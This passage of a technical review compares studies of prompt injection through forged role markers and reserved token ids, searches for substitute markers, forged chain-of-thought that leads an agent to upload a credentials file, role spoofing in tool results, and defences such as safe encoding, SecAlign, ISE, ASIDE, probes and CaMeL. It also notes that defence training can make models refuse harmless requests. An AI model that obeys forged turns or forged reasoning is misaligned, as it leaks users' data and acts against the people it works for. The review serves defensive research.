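A warning about the user message helps only when the model treats the forged text as part of that message, and removing the reserved ids makes the model more likely to do so.

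### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Zhan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the forged text | tool result | user message |
| Attacker's goal | a tool call | a fixed string in the reply |
| Models | Qwen3, Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B | Gemma-4, Llama-3.1, Ministral-3, Qwen3.8, GPT-OSS |
| Warning in the system message | not varied | absent or present |

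The choice of models clearly affects the averages, since both studies found large differences between models in the same test. But it cannot fully explain the difference between their results, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B with a similar attack, in which the attacker forged an assistant reply and then a user request. Without reserved ids, the attack's success rate fell from 100.0% to 45.4% in a tool result, but only to 99.7% in a user message.

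The effect of the warning is easier to isolate, because Yang and colleagues changed it while keeping the model and the attack the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the warning increased the value of the reserved ids from 0.3 points to 48.3, close to the 54.6 points that Zhan and colleagues measured for the similar attack. Reserved ids seem to matter most when the model has reason to distrust the surrounding text. A tool result may provide that reason without a warning, since developers increasingly train models to give tool output less authority than user messages. This plausibly explains the disagreement, but neither study tested it directly.

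The defence's effect also depends on the attacker's wording. In a test without the warning, Yang and colleagues used a second instruction, which asked for a verification code. The forged user turn succeeded on average 90.8% of the time with reserved ids and 92.0% without them. On Ministral-3-8B, the ids raised attack success by 32.8 points with the first instruction but did not raise it with the second.

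The available data cannot separate the effect of the forged text's location from the effect of the attacker's goal, because all the tool-result attacks tried to trigger a tool call and all the user-message attacks tried to make the model output a target string. Testing both goals in both locations on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same wording and system message throughout, could settle this. Until then, the results from Zhan and colleagues are the better guide for agents that read web pages and files, because their tests are closer to that use.

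### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

In February 2026, Deng and colleagues compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B. They selected cases in which their Phantom attack worked and a plain injection failed, then split each marker into single characters. This lowered the probability of the target tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the angle brackets with HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack relies on text that looks like a tag, and that the special tokens themselves matter little.

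Zhan and colleagues argue that the measure was too close to its maximum to detect the effect. They applied the same kind of split to their own attack. When Qwen3-8B responded normally, attack success was 54 points lower than in a control with the same number of extra tokens. They also supplied the start of a tool call and measured the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool. On Qwen3-8B, this probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%. On Llama-3.1, where it started lower, it fell from 95.52% to 55.72%.

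The two measurements can differ so much because a model given the start of a tool call can only choose which tool to call, while in a normal run it can also answer without calling one. Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the "tool_call" token, which could mean the opening tag rather than the tool's name, so the reproduction may not be exact. Either way, we cannot tell from a value of 100% in the original condition whether the reserved ids made the attack stronger than it needed to be.

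Case selection does not explain the null result. When Zhan and colleagues applied similar criteria to their own data, the identity gap on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

However, the type of forged block may partly explain the null result. Phantom forges an assistant reply followed by a user request, and Zhan and colleagues' similar block worked equally well on Qwen3-8B with and without reserved ids. Deng and colleagues may have been partly right for that model and attack type. But Zhan and colleagues split that block's markers into normal subwords, and character-by-character splitting weakened their original attack on Qwen3-8B far more. Testing the block with both kinds of split, and counting successful attacks instead of measuring probabilities, would show how much of the null result came from the measure.

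## Attacks that need no control token, and the defences that address them

Safe encoding keeps reserved ids out of untrusted text, but the attacker can still write anything else. Zhan and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knows about the defence and searches for substitutes for the markers. On four models, the attack's success rate with the best substitute was within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of its rate on an undefended system.

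### Searching for substitute markers

For each model, the team prepared 115 to 133 replacements for the forged markers and confirmed that none produced a reserved id under safe encoding. Six followed simple respelling rules fixed in advance. The others included many more character changes, as well as ordinary tokens whose input vectors lie close to those of reserved tokens. The team tested every replacement on calibration cases, then tested the most successful one on separate cases. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for InjecAgent's direct-harm cases.

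| Model | No defence | Safe encoding, best of six fixed rules | Safe encoding, best after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The defence lowers attack success by 11 to 52 points against the six fixed rules, but by at most 12 points against the search. The search recovered all of the attack success that the defence had removed for data stealing on Qwen3-8B.

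On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best substitute was an ordinary token whose vector was close to the reserved token's. This fits the earlier experiment in which such a vector restored the attack on Llama-3.1. Replacements that only altered a marker's characters succeeded in 50% to 59% of Llama-3.1's calibration cases, so looking like the marker helped the attacker little.

A filter is unlikely to stop these substitutes. They belong to the model's normal vocabulary and need not look like markers, so blocking them would damage ordinary text. Limiting requests does not help either, because the attacker can run the whole search on a private copy of an open model. Safe encoding still weakens attacks copied from a public template and forces the attacker to find a new substitute for each model family.

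### How a model infers who is speaking

Some attacks work without role markers or any substitute for them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell) argues that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, so text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority, whatever tags surround it. The paper calls this role confusion.

To measure it, they built role probes. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that takes this list and estimates the probability of each role. For a token *t* with hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>*, the "CoTness" of the token is

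CoTness(*t*) = *P*(reasoning | *h<sub>t</sub>*).

CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a model's reasoning. "Userness" is the same measure for the user role.

In ordinary conversations, tags and style go together, so a probe trained on such conversations could learn either one. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each passage of web text in the tags of every role in turn. Because the words were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

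They then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with gpt-oss-20b, and changed only its tags.

| Tags around the conversation | Average CoTness of the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

Even with user tags around everything, the reasoning text had a Userness of only 2%. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to style, both in untagged text and in text whose tags contradicted its style. This suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

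One conversation is weak evidence, but a test on 200 conversations gave a similar result. The team moved user-written text from user tags into tool tags, as happens in an indirect injection. Across four models, Userness fell by only 3 to 12 points and stayed between 76% and 88%.

### Forged reasoning

If a model identifies its own reasoning by style, an attacker can get it to accept a conclusion by writing in that style. Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent with access to a command line and a file of credentials. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page and warned it about malicious commands in the page. The page contained a hidden instruction to upload the credentials.

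The command alone succeeded on 0% to 2% of the 100 pages for every model except gpt-oss-20b, for which it succeeded on 26%. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning that approved the upload raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% for all the models, which included members of the GPT-5 family. An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to send the file, even if the upload failed.

The forged paragraph adds an argument as well as a style, so this comparison cannot show which one made the attack succeed. A separate test separated the two using 313 harmful requests in a chat setting. When another language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument, attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the clipped sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%.

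The rewriting might also have weakened the arguments, but their quality seems to matter little. Forgeries that gave absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible reasons.

A further experiment used ordinary injections without forged reasoning. The team put the same upload command inside 212 different frames, some of which explicitly labelled the text as coming from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. They then grouped the attempts by the Userness of the command alone. The success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the team adjusted statistically for the role declared in each frame. It is therefore a useful warning sign, although a correlation on one model cannot prove that role confusion causes the model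 to obey.

### What this means for reasoning tags

The forged reasoning contained no reasoning tags, so a filter would have nothing to remove and a safe encoder would leave the tokens unchanged. A harness should still block typed reasoning tags, for the reasons given earlier, but a developer should not count on this to protect against forged reasoning.

The rewriting test suggests another defence, in which a separate model with no tools restates untrusted text in plain prose before the agent reads it. This would remove much of the style that made the forgeries work, but the agent would lose the exact wording, so the defence is unsuitable for source code. An injection could also cause the rewriting model to keep the attacker's style. The rewriting model in the experiment had a much easier job, because it was instructed to remove the style from a text already known to be a forgery.

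Model developers can train against the known forgeries, and Ye and colleagues expect newer models to catch this pattern more often. They also warn that a model that cannot distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation has to discount both, and may then act less reliably on its own conclusions.

### Whether style and reserved ids can both matter

Removing reserved ids stopped half or more of the successful attacks on some models. This result seems to conflict with role confusion, but the experiments changed different things.

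| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged turns, Zhan and colleagues | all the text | whether the markers have reserved ids | success falls 39 to 66 points on three models, and 8 or less on Qwen3-8B |
| Role probes, Ye and colleagues | the words of the conversation | the real tags around it | perceived role hardly changes |
| Forged reasoning, Ye and colleagues | the argument and the real tags | the writing style | success falls from 61% to 10% |

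Both can be true if a model combines several clues about who is speaking. The probe experiments show that a genuine tool tag often does not outweigh text that sounds like a user. They do not test a false boundary that an attacker adds just before an instruction, where the boundary and the style suggest the same speaker. A role marker that is too weak to override style can still add to its effect when the two agree.

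The earlier results on Qwen3-8B, where only the split markers depended on the model's reasoning, support this reading.

The reserved ids also seem to mark the start of a new turn more than its rank. When Zhan and colleagues changed the forged system turn to a user turn, the identity gap moved by less than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. A real system message does not guarantee authority either. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models harmless but conflicting instructions. In tasks that required choosing a tool or file, a policy in the real system message prevailed 6 to 49 points less often than the same words in a user message with a label naming the operator. The tests involved no attacker, but they show that a plain label can strongly affect which instruction a model follows.

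In the strongest version of role confusion, a model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role's tags. This cannot be true of every model, because changing only the token ids made a large difference on three of them. The model that Ye and colleagues studied most closely, gpt-oss-20b, provides little evidence either way, because it followed nearly every injection in the tests by Yang and colleagues, whatever the encoding.

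Running the role probes on the matched and split prompts would be a more direct test. If both accounts are right, splitting the markers should sharply lower the Userness of the attacker's instruction on Llama-3.1 and change it much less on Qwen3-8B.

### Impersonating the user on newer models

Attacks that combine the wording of a user's request with imitation role markers also work on more recent models. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, put fake user messages of this kind into tool results. They also gave each model the same malicious tasks as real user requests, because a model may refuse some tasks whoever asks. The table shows how often each model carried out the task in AgentDojo's workspace setting.

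| Model | Requested by the real user | Injected in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

On four of the six models, the injected request worked nearly as well as a real one. In a second test, where the attacker's tasks were as harmless as the user's, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

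The tests favour the attacker in one respect, because the tool did not escape the injected text before passing it to the model. Open models' tokenizers convert typed markers into control tokens by default. Edelman and colleagues therefore overstate the protection in open models when they treat the imitation markers as ordinary text and state that modern templates keep special tokens out of messages. The closed models in the table probably did receive the markers as text, because most providers reportedly filter incoming requests. If so, their results show how much an attacker can achieve without any control token.

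Edelman and colleagues asked models who had written a given passage. Misleading style and misleading structure each fooled every model often, but the proportions differed between models. A defence that removes one of these clues may therefore work well on one model and poorly on another.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the model to resist instructions that appear in data. In addition to the filter described earlier, StruQ fine-tunes a model on examples in which the data section contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a desirable answer over an undesirable one to the same injected prompt. Instruction hierarchy training covers more roles and teaches the model the ranking among them that forged turns exploit.

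This kind of training works well against fixed sets of attacks and only slightly reduces performance on ordinary tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which applies the SecAlign method to larger models, reports that attack success on Qwen3.6-27B fell from 26.7% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and from 22.9% to 2.3% on InjecAgent. The share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the model completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

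Attackers who adapt to the defence succeed far more often. StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written injections, but *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that an automated search using the model's internal gradients succeeded about 60% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a search-based attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of agent cases. The same team trained an attacking model against StruQ, which mostly learned to impersonate system prompts. This is what we would expect from role confusion, because StruQ's training had taught the defended model to distrust the data section without giving it a dependable way to recognise a false speaker.

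*SecPO* (2026) describes training on injections that an adaptive attacker has already optimised. On Llama-3.1-8B, two search attacks with a budget of 800 succeeded in 89.1% and 84.6% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, but in only about 12% against the new method. The success rate of a third attack fell from 95.1% to 7.0%. Average performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. These figures come from the method's own developers, and StruQ also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

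In a small simulated training pipeline, Edelman and colleagues found that teaching a model to resist style-based injections made it more vulnerable to false structure. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against style-based injections also failed to stop attacks that use false structure. Safe encoding complements such training because it removes the part of the false structure that depends on reserved ids.

This kind of training can also degrade a model's performance more than standard benchmarks suggest. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links it to shortcuts that make models refuse harmless requests and handle unfamiliar harmless input less well. Agents that work with documentation or instruction manuals are especially vulnerable to this problem because their legitimate data is full of commands.

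### Separate vectors for instructions and data

A role marker appears once, at the start of a message, and the model must track it through everything that follows. Embedding-level defences instead mark every token. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a learned vector to each token's input that indicates the token's type of source. ASIDE rotates the input vectors of data tokens, so the same word has different vectors in instructions and data. An attacker who controls only characters cannot change either signal if the harness labels the sources correctly.

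Yang and colleagues compared these methods on three checkpoints released by researchers in this area. All three came from the same base model and instruction tuning, and differed only in how they separated instructions from data. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for standard tokenization and the second for nameless tokenization.

| | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% / 85.5% | 74.7% |
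| Attack with no markers | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Lookalike markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged user turn | 61.1% / 60.8% | 26.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Forged system turn | 98.0% / 66.6% | 20.6% / 63.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped essentially every attack, including the lookalikes that safe encoding cannot affect, but it lowered accuracy on simple tasks by 11.4 points. ISE kept nearly all of the accuracy and stopped most lookalikes, but it doubled the plain injection's success rate. Adding nameless tokenization to ISE stopped nearly all forged user turns, although, as noted earlier, forged system turns succeeded more often. A developer who combines two defences has to test them together, even when each helps on its own.

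None of these attacks was adapted to the defence, so the zeros for ASIDE are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who searches for a way past it. Someone using an existing hosted model can't apply either method, because both require changing the model and training it further.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that no model can prevent every injection if instructions and data share representations without an enforced separation. Part of the argument is that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can phrase the same instruction in infinitely many ways. This is a good reason not to expect training to guarantee protection. The proof does not establish how often attacks will succeed, so it does not rule out a defence that stops nearly all of them.

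### Detecting a mismatch between source and style

Role probes can also serve as detectors. The harness tracks which passages came from a tool, so a strong user signal inside one is suspicious. Ordinary injection classifiers can't make this comparison because they use only the text. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens, which contain no style to learn, and report that the probes separate clean prompts from those with a fake user near-perfectly. They also note that Anthropic uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

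*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted role probes to look for system-like text in user messages, with less favourable results. On a Qwen and a Gemma model, the probe ranked a random attack above a random harmless example with a probability between 0.63 and 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. This was an exploratory test of a different role and channel, so it does not refute the other study, but it shows that the method needs testing on each new use.

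A probe needs the model's hidden states, so only providers and people who host their own models can use one. Harmless tool results can also sound like a user. For example, an agent that reads email will constantly find requests written by one person to another, and a detector that flags them all would be useless.

### Limiting what the agent can do

System-level defences restrict the damage an injection can do when it misleads the model. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call. The second extracts values from the untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

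In the experiment with forged reasoning, the user asked only for a summary, so the first model would write a program that fetches the page and summarises it. Even if the second model accepted the forged reasoning completely, it could not add an upload step to the program. This protection does not depend on markers, style or the model's ability to recognise an attack.

Separating instructions from data is a weaker defence when the user's task needs a value from an untrusted page. If the user asks the agent to email a report to the address listed there, the attacker can supply a different address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt a tool's arguments even when the agent obeys no outside instruction. CaMeL records where each value came from, so a policy can block the email or ask the user to confirm it, but someone has to write that policy.

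Planning in advance also rules out some useful work. An agent cannot follow the steps in a repair guide if it must choose every action before reading the guide. In the earlier tests of agent data injection, the strict version of CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

Under a simpler rule, once the agent has read untrusted text, the harness withdraws tools that can send data out or make changes, or asks the user before each use. These tools include web fetching, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the URL. The rule is easy to add to an existing harness, but it interrupts any task that mixes reading with acting, and people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. The harness should build each approval request from the tool call's arguments rather than the model's explanation, which may repeat a forged message the model has accepted.
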